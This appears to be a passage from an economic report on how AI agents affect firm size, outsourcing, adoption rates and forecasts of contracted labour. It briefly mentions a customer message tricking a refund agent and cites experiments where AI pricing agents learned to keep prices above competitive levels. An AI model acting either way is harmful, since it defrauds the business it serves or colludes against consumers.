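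However, the data argument doesn't clearly favor doing work in-house. A retailer with 10,000 customer queries a month learns only from those, while an outsourcing company that runs the same kind of agent for 100 such retailers can learn from a million, if its contracts let it pool them. Feedback from data could therefore produce a few giant suppliers instead of a few giant retailers. Neither may gain an advantage if the developer of the underlying model makes the same improvements available to everyone.

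Hadfield and Koh also warn against treating size as proof of harm. Large firms don't necessarily have market power, which is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level. A conglomerate that sells furniture, insurance and software, for example, may have strong competitors in all three markets. Market power doesn't always hurt consumers either.

### Experts and the size of their teams

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, show that the effect of AI on firms can reverse as it improves. In their model, firms consist of workers who attempt problems and experts who help when the workers get stuck. A worker with knowledge z solves a share z of problems alone. Each request for help takes up a fraction h of an expert's time, so one expert can support

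n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. If h is 0.5, an expert can support five workers who solve 60% of problems alone, or ten who solve 80%.

The table shows the largest teams in a numerical example where h is 0.5 and people's knowledge is spread evenly from zero to one. AI agents can replace workers of equal knowledge, and there is more than enough computing power to pair agents with every expert who wants them.

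| | Problems the best workers solve alone | Workers or agents per expert | People in that firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Basic AI | 42.5% | 3.5 | 1 |
| Advanced AI | 85% | 13.3 | 1 |

Basic AI shrinks the largest teams by changing who does which job. Agents make routine work cheaper, so demand for experts rises and the best human workers move up to fill those roles. IESE Business School gives the example of a law firm whose best associates become partners. The workers still doing routine work need more help, as do the agents. Basic AI therefore makes organizations smaller, less productive and more centralized, while AI that can do a partner's work makes them larger and more productive.

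In the last row, one person directs agents that do the work of 13 people. This firm would be tiny if measured by employees, but one of the largest in the model if measured by output.

The model can't show whether markets become concentrated, because it assumes that firms have no fixed costs, compete perfectly and rent the same AI on the same terms. It also assumes that each expert works in the same firm as the people who ask for help. In practice, a furniture chain can employ the lawyer who corrects its agents or pay a law firm by the hour, and the model represents both arrangements as the same team.

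### Startups with fewer employees

New companies are a good place to look for changes in firm size because they can operate with a small staff without dismissing anyone. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, studied startups that use AI to change how their employees work or build it into what they sell. According to HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, their sample includes nearly 2,900 startups from 2020 to 2024 that went through Y Combinator, a program that funds and trains new companies. They also analyzed tens of thousands of venture-backed American startups and linked both groups to employee records.

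*AI-Native Firms* reports that AI-native startups had 25% fewer employees than other startups of the same industry and age. Their share of engineers was 13% higher, and their shares of entry-level workers and managers were each about 15% lower. Investors valued the two groups about equally.

Press reports have presented differences in shares of staff as differences in numbers of staff. Fortune (2026) wrote that AI-native startups employ around 15% fewer entry-level workers, and The Next Web wrote in *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* that they employ 13% more engineers. Both figures compare shares, and AI-native startups have smaller staffs. If an ordinary startup has 20 employees, of whom eight are entry-level and eight are engineers, the AI-native equivalent has 15, with about five entry-level workers and seven engineers. It therefore has over a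 third fewer entry-level workers and also fewer engineers.

The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the difference, since founders who build around AI may have preferred small teams anyway. Similar valuations also don't mean similar sales, because investors may be paying for expected growth in AI. Kim and Koning find that building AI into the product is a main way these startups expand knowledge work without large teams. A legal startup whose software reviews contracts needs fewer lawyers than one that sells lawyers' time, but it may not have replaced any of its own contractors.

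In *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, written for Carta, which sells software to startups, Walker (2026) reports that AI-native companies employ fewer people but spend as much as before or more, with model fees replacing payroll. Buying computing from a provider instead of hiring moves work out of the firm, whereas the furniture shop brought work in-house when it stopped buying from freelancers.

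*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating AI's effect because it follows existing startups through the release of ChatGPT. Startups whose tasks were more exposed to generative AI cut staff within two quarters, mainly in junior and implementation roles. They also became more productive, grew faster and moved through funding rounds sooner. Meanwhile, venture capitalists made smaller investments in more companies, and hiring by new firms offset the cuts at existing ones. Elena Simintzi, one of the researchers, told UNC Kenan-Flagler (2026) that AI can create "not more jobs, but more firms". That would make firms smaller on average without making markets more concentrated.

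### Employment at companies that buy AI

Established companies show a different pattern. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked AI payments in Ramp's records to employment histories from online professional profiles for 21,559 American companies. Kharazian and Stevens work at Ramp, and Simon works at Revelio Labs, which compiles the employment data.

A company counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months. The study then sorted adopters by AI spending per employee in those first months. The top third averaged about $34 per employee a month, and the rest about $3. The study used difference-in-differences to compare adopters with companies that later adopted at a similar intensity but had not yet done so. Companies that never adopted would have been a poor comparison because they were already growing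 more slowly.

| Change in employees, average over the 24 months after adoption | Heavy spenders | Light spenders |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | +10.2% | −0.6% (not significant) |
| Entry-level | +12.0% | −1.7% (not significant) |
| Engineering | +7.3% | −0.4% (not significant) |
| Customer service | +6.3% | −2.0% (not significant) |

The growth was gradual, reaching about 2% after three months and about 32% after 18. In separate estimates by industry, it was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media companies.

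The heavy spenders were small, averaging 27 employees before adoption, so 10% growth means fewer than three extra people. The results also don't establish that AI caused the hiring. A startup that raises $5 million may buy AI subscriptions and start recruiting in the same month. Among adopters, 34% had venture capital, versus 9.5% of companies that never adopted. Using later adopters as the comparison group doesn't solve this problem if companies tend to adopt just as they begin to expand. The heavy spenders' employment had also differed from the comparison group's in 3 of the 11 earlier months tested.

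These results and Kim and Koning's can both be true. A startup can have 15 employees while its peers have 20, and still grow to 17 after spending more on AI. Gupta and colleagues' finding is harder to reconcile, but they studied the first months after ChatGPT's release and sorted startups by what AI could do, while Kharazian and colleagues sorted companies by their spending on AI.

The study didn't track payments to suppliers, which is an important gap for understanding contracted labor. Stevens's earlier work with Ramp's records found that companies that relied on freelancers spent less on them while buying more AI. If the same companies were also hiring, some may have moved contracted work to new employees with AI tools. The extra customer-service staff might include people who took over calls from an outsourcing company, or they might just be serving more customers.

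### Whether large firms gain on their rivals

Before AI, the use of information technology was associated with rising market concentration. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the four largest firms' share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Companies that invested more in information technology grew larger, mainly in sales rather than employees. The trucking evidence suggests that outsourcing increased during part of the same period, so an industry can become more concentrated while its firms contract out more.

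There is less evidence on AI itself. Kharazian and colleagues cite a study by Babina and colleagues in which firms with more AI-skilled workers grew faster in sales and employment. In their own data, about 40% of companies with at least 250 employees had adopted AI, compared with 12% to 14% of those with fewer than ten, although small adopters spend more per employee. These results do not show that AI has raised concentration in any industry.

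The earlier pattern may not repeat, because Walmart built a private network that its small rivals couldn't afford, while anyone can rent an AI model. This could reduce a large firm's advantage. For example, suppose a small furniture chain needs 150 contract reviews a year and a large one needs 3,000, with the same costs as before.

| Cost per review | Small chain | Large chain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
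| Before AI | $500 (buys) | $220 (inside) | $280 |
| AI cuts internal costs only | $350 (inside) | $65 (inside) | $285 |
| The law firm also cuts its price to $200 | $200 (buys) | $65 (inside) | $135 |

The large chain keeps its advantage if only internal costs fall, because it spreads the fixed cost over more reviews. It loses about half of that advantage if the law firm also passes its own savings on to clients. Competition among outside suppliers therefore protects small firms from larger rivals, even when the small firms could do the work themselves.

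AI could also help new companies catch up by copying what older ones have learned. IESE Business School describes a model by Talamàs and Martin Beraja in which mature companies are more productive because they have had longer to learn how to run their operations. If AI makes more of that knowledge easy to record and spread between companies, new companies start closer to mature ones in productivity. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict the opposite. Both arguments begin with AI turning experience into something a company can copy, but they differ on whether the copy stays inside the firm that made it.

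### Dependence on a few model providers

A firm that replaces its contractors with agents usually ends up with fewer suppliers. Suppose a company buys equal amounts of work from 40 freelancers and agencies. The sum of their squared shares, the index that Bergeaud and colleagues applied to occupations, is 0.025. If the company instead splits its spending 70/30 between two model providers, the index rises to 0.58.

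Interruptions are a more serious risk of this concentration than higher prices. If the company now pays $40,000 a year for its models, it would still spend far less than before even if the price doubled. But if its main provider has an outage or retires a model, 70% of the work can stop on the same day, and the freelancers may have found other clients by then. By comparison, the company loses 2.5% of its contracted work for a while when one of 40 freelancers falls ill.

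How much a provider can charge depends on how easily its customers can leave. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2024 survey of around 100 large companies by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. It found that 94% were using existing models and most were designing their applications so that they could switch models with little more than a change to the software connection. Aravind Srinivas, founder of the AI search company Perplexity, called selling models a losing game because customers leave as soon as someone offers a better one for less.

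That survey predates the wide use of agents, which are probably harder to move between providers. A company may have to adjust an agent's instructions, reconnect its tools, review its access to data and rerun its test cases. Suppose a company has 20 agents and moving each one costs $3,000 in staff time, or $60,000 in total. If it expects to stay with the new provider for two years, its current provider can charge up to $30,000 a year more than a rival before switching saves money. If the rival charges $40,000 a year, that is a 75% markup. The company can reduce this potential markup by keeping its agents portable and continuously running some of its work on a second provider's model.

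Easy switching doesn't guarantee many providers, either. In Ide and Talamàs's model, if several AI systems need similar computing power, firms use only the best one. A large difference in quality deters switching just as a switching cost does. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. For every 100 projects worth $600 each, a company that switched from Claude to GPT-6 Astra would have to buy about 20 more from freelancers, for about $12,300. Anthropic could charge a premium of up to roughly that amount, but only until a competitor caught up. Goldfarb expects competition among several models, including open ones that anyone can run, to limit what developers can charge.

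Shared models could also weaken competition among the firms that rent them. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent AI agents that set prices repeatedly learned to keep them above the competitive level. They raise the possibility that a developer could sell agents that are good at keeping prices high when competing against copies of themselves. A hundred furniture shops that rented the same pricing agent might then charge much as a single large retailer would, even though no shop had grown and the industry's sales were no more concentrated. Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence from German petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms in 2017, but those algorithms were much simpler than today's agents.

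## How fast companies adopt agents, and what forecasters expect

Most American businesses still don't use AI. According to the latest Census Bureau figures, which Goldman Sachs tracks, 25.0% of US establishments use it and 28.2% expect to within six months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). In computing and publishing, more than 60% use it.

### What the adoption figures count

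The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in any of its functions during the last two weeks. A business can answer yes if one employee polished an email with a chatbot, so the figure is very weak evidence about the use of agents.

The question has also changed twice in a year. Until November 2025 it covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 10% of businesses said yes. A broader wording raised that to about 18%, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. On October 19, 2026, after an executive order, the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The new question also lists more examples, including marketing, coding and customer service. The 25.0% figure probably comes from this version, so part of the recent rise may have occurred because the examples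 reminded people of uses they had forgotten.

AI use rises with company size, but only among larger firms. In averages up to early October, just before the new wording took effect, Willison found that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49 and 23.3% of those with one to four.

Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June.

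| Survey | What counts as a yes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | The business used AI in the last two weeks | 25% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | An executive says the firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, mid-2026 | The organization regularly uses AI in at least one function | 89% |
| McKinsey, sales of $1 billion or more | The organization is scaling agents, beyond a pilot | 40% |
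| McKinsey, sales below $1 billion | The same | 22% |

Much of the gap between 25% and 89% probably comes from who answers each survey. A five-person plumbing business counts as much as a bank in the Census figure, whereas over a third of McKinsey's respondents work for billion-dollar companies. McKinsey's figures are therefore a better guide to companies that buy a lot of outsourcing, while the Census figures are better for small firms that occasionally hire a freelancer.

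McKinsey also separates regular use of agents from trials. Among the large companies, 40% were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier, while another 33% were only experimenting with them or running pilots. Among smaller companies, 22% were scaling agents, about the same as in 2025, and 37% were still trying them out. These figures overstate how much work agents do, because a company counts if it is scaling them in just one function. No more than 12% of organizations were scaling agents in any one function. The most common functions were IT, knowledge management and software engineering.

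As in 2025, 37% of McKinsey's respondents said that AI had contributed to operating profit, and only about 6% reported both significant value and a contribution of at least 5% of operating profit. Savings from replacing contractors could easily be too small to notice in these figures. For example, a company with $80 million in operating profit that saves $1 million on outside writers raises its profit by just over 1%.

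None of these adoption questions covers whether AI replaced a supplier, and surveys about employment can't show it either. Tabarrok notes that when the Census Bureau asked businesses in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their total employment, 95.7% reported no change. A furniture shop that had replaced its freelance writer with an agent would have been correct to report no change, because the freelancer was never on its payroll.

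McKinsey's most relevant survey question is about software, and 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with AI coding agents. This is a clear shift from buying to making, but packaged software isn't contracted labor, and even one small feature counts. McKinsey paid for the survey and sells advice on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the results, as do the companies behind several of the surveys of legal departments.

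### From a capable agent to a cancelled contract

A company can have access to a good enough agent for years before it stops paying a supplier. For example, a retailer might send an outsourcing company 10,000 customer queries a month. An in-house agent would need to be able to read orders, track parcels and issue refunds. The supplier's staff can already do this, perhaps through the supplier's own software, and the supplier may also have the only record of how they handled unusual complaints.

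The retailer's security staff then have to decide what the agent may do without approval, because a customer could write a message that tricks it into refunding an order that never existed. Someone also has to redesign the work around the agent and decide which queries go to a person, what that person sees, and who checks a sample of the rest. Nearly three-quarters of the companies that benefit most from AI in McKinsey's survey had fundamentally redesigned their work, compared with a quarter of the others. Only 92 respondents were in the first group, and successful companies may find it easier to reorganize. But Tara Balakrishnan, who worked on the survey, also thinks that companies' ability to absorb change increasingly limits adoption. About one in five survey respondents said that AI's running costs had also held back its use.

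Contracts also delay replacement. Suppose an outsourcing company has 900 clients on three-year contracts, and 300 of these expire each year. If 30% of clients leave at renewal, the company loses 90 a year, or 10% of the original 900. It takes three years to lose all 270, even if an agent could have done the work for all of them from the start.

The delay can also hide that clients have changed their minds. In the right-hand columns, the share who leave at renewal rises from 10% to 50%.

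| Year | Leave at renewal | Original clients left | Leave at renewal | Original clients left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 810 | 10% | 870 |
| 2 | 30% | 720 | 30% | 780 |
| 3 | 30% | 630 | 50% | 630 |
| 4 | 30% | 567 | 50% | 495 |

In the second case, the supplier loses only 3% of its clients in the first year, which would look like ordinary turnover. By the third year, half of the clients that have a choice are leaving.

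Preparation time makes the wait longer. Suppose the retailer needs 15 months for access, security review, testing and redesign, but its contract expires in six. It won't be ready by then, so it will renew, and if it signs for another three years, it can't leave for three and a half years. If all 900 clients needed 15 months to prepare, 375 contracts would expire before the clients were ready. If those clients all renewed for the full term, the average wait across all 900 would be 33 months. A one-year extension would avoid much of the added delay, though the supplier might charge more for it.

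These figures don't account for clients that reduce their orders without ending the contract. If the retailer pays by the case and has promised no minimum volume, it can send fewer queries as soon as its agent works. Klarna reduced its orders in this way, and the rapid fall in content moderation at TP suggests that TP's clients could too. Contract terms therefore slow the loss of business most where the client has committed to a volume or handed over a whole process, such as payroll.

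Still, today's outsourcing results partly reflect old decisions. If three-year contracts expire at an even rate, the average one in force in December 2026 was signed in about June 2025, before the Remote Labor Index came out. The best agent scored 2.5% on the index at its release.

Firms can replace freelance work with almost no such delay. The furniture shop can stop ordering product descriptions at the end of the month. An agent can write them from the manufacturers' data sheets, without access to customers' records or the power to issue refunds. If an agent became good enough for both jobs on the same day, the freelancer could lose the work within weeks, while the outsourcing company could lose its work in two or three years.

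### How long a task agents can complete

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person. To get these times, METR mostly pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

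METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. In simplified form,

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and b is 1.

| Success rate the firm needs | Longest task on which the agent achieves it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 64% | 6 hours 45 minutes |
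| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 20 minutes |

The 64% row matches the earlier $500 job, where 5% of the agent's attempts contained an expensive error that nobody noticed. So a firm that uses a model's 12-hour horizon to plan a contractor's replacement may be considering jobs almost twice as long as it should.

Horizons grew quickly until METR could barely measure them. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. The margin of error was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were long enough. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

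Small choices in the analysis also matter more now. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modeling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons was easier to achieve than the chart suggests.

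The growth rate of the time horizon is also uncertain. Cotra, who now works at METR, estimates that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. In a year, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 39 hours at the slower rate and 96 at the faster one. A forecast of when agents will manage a two-week project therefore depends heavily on which rate continues.

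METR's tasks resemble contracted labor more than employees' work. They are self-contained and clearly specified, and the people METR times are new to the project. METR compares these people to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An employee who knows the codebase would usually be faster, so a task that METR rates at eight hours may take someone on staff only a few hours.

Many freelance jobs are messier than this, and most outsourced processes are much messier. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, included much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that progress continued on tasks that a computer can check,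 but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Similarly, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 specifically on verifiable tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between such tests and real work is enormous. The essay compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

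That comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because it sets the best model in the world against the models the two companies were using. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. The extrapolations also start from a separate index of benchmark scores, not from METR's own tests of these models. Naam discusses the further objection that employees may give an AI tasks that nobody could complete.

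Even a large overstatement would leave a gap that matters for outsourcing. Contracted work falls somewhere between METR's tasks and the messy work inside OpenAI and Google, because a client has to explain a job to an outsider but seldom explains it as well as METR does. A small programming job with automatic tests is close to METR's tasks, but a payroll contract is closer to the messy work, so METR's horizon is a poor guide to when an agent could take it over.

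### Forecasts and their record

Businesses have predicted their own short-term use of AI fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use it within six months, and by the end of June about that many did, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put expected use at 20% to 23% in the six months to early May. By late 2026, actual use was 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier, although the survey's new wording may account for some of that.

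Managers have done much worse at predicting what AI would do to their workforces. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce within a year, but only 14% of the 2026 respondents reported that it had. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern, so a change in who responded doesn't explain the gap. In the 2026 survey, 39% expect a decline. If they overestimate by the same ratio as the 2025 respondents, about 17% will see one.

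Cotra, by contrast, forecast too little progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median estimate for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, already above the long-run trend. By March the longest horizon had reached half that, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative.

Gartner predicted in August 2022 that conversational AI would cut contact centers' labor costs by $80 billion in 2026, twice the 2025 revenue of the Philippine outsourcing industry. Savings that large should have greatly affected suppliers, but employment in the Philippine industry was still growing in August 2026, and TP's staff costs have not fallen relative to its revenue. The prediction looks much too high, at least for outsourced work, though nobody can observe what clients would have spent without AI.

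| Forecast | Made | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses, on their own use of AI | Mid-2026 | 22.7% within six months | 25.0% |
| McKinsey's respondents, on AI shrinking their workforce | Mid-2025 | 32% within a year | 14% |
| Cotra, on the longest 50% time horizon | January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by March |
| Gartner, on contact-center labor | August 2022 | $80 billion saved in 2026 | No sign of it at outsourcing suppliers |
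| Upwork, on services sold | Late 2025 | Growth of 4% to 6% in 2026 | Down 10% in the third quarter |

In these cases, forecasters underestimated how fast the technology would improve and overestimated how fast it would reduce employment. The exception is Upwork, which expected growth but had a steep decline. This fits the difference in delays, since Upwork's clients can leave at the end of a job. But changes in online search also hurt the company, and five forecasts are too few to establish a pattern.

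Several forecasts are not yet due. Gartner predicted in March 2025 that AI agents would resolve 80% of common customer-service issues without human help by 2029. It also predicted that by 2027 half of the organizations that planned to cut their customer-service workforce significantly would abandon those plans. Both predictions could come true. If three-quarters of the retailer's 10,000 queries are common ones, agents that resolve 80% of those would handle 6,000 queries and leave 4,000 for people. If AI also becomes as expensive per case as Gartner expects, companies will have another reason to keep people.

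The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed predict that over the next three years AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% on average and cut employment by 0.7%, or seven jobs at a firm of 1,000. About nine in ten had seen no effect on either in the previous three years. Employees, by contrast, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

Goldman Sachs expects far more disruption, but later. Its economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Briggs finds that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers displaced by automation. No wave of AI layoffs came in 2026, and the bank expects companies to keep hiring and firing little for another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Monthly announced job cuts that employers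 blamed on AI fell from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October.

Such counts would miss most of the contracted labor that agents replace. A client that cancels an outsourcing contract lays nobody off, and if the supplier then lays off staff, it may blame the lost client. Contracted workers may also be replaced sooner than employees. Skeptics of the Goldman forecast think bosses keep employees for reasons that have little to do with output, and those reasons presumably protect a supplier's staff much less. A recession would give clients another reason to reopen contracts early or let them lapse. If Briggs is right about downturns, the slow decline in the renewal example could become sudden, and contracted labor could be among the first costs cut.
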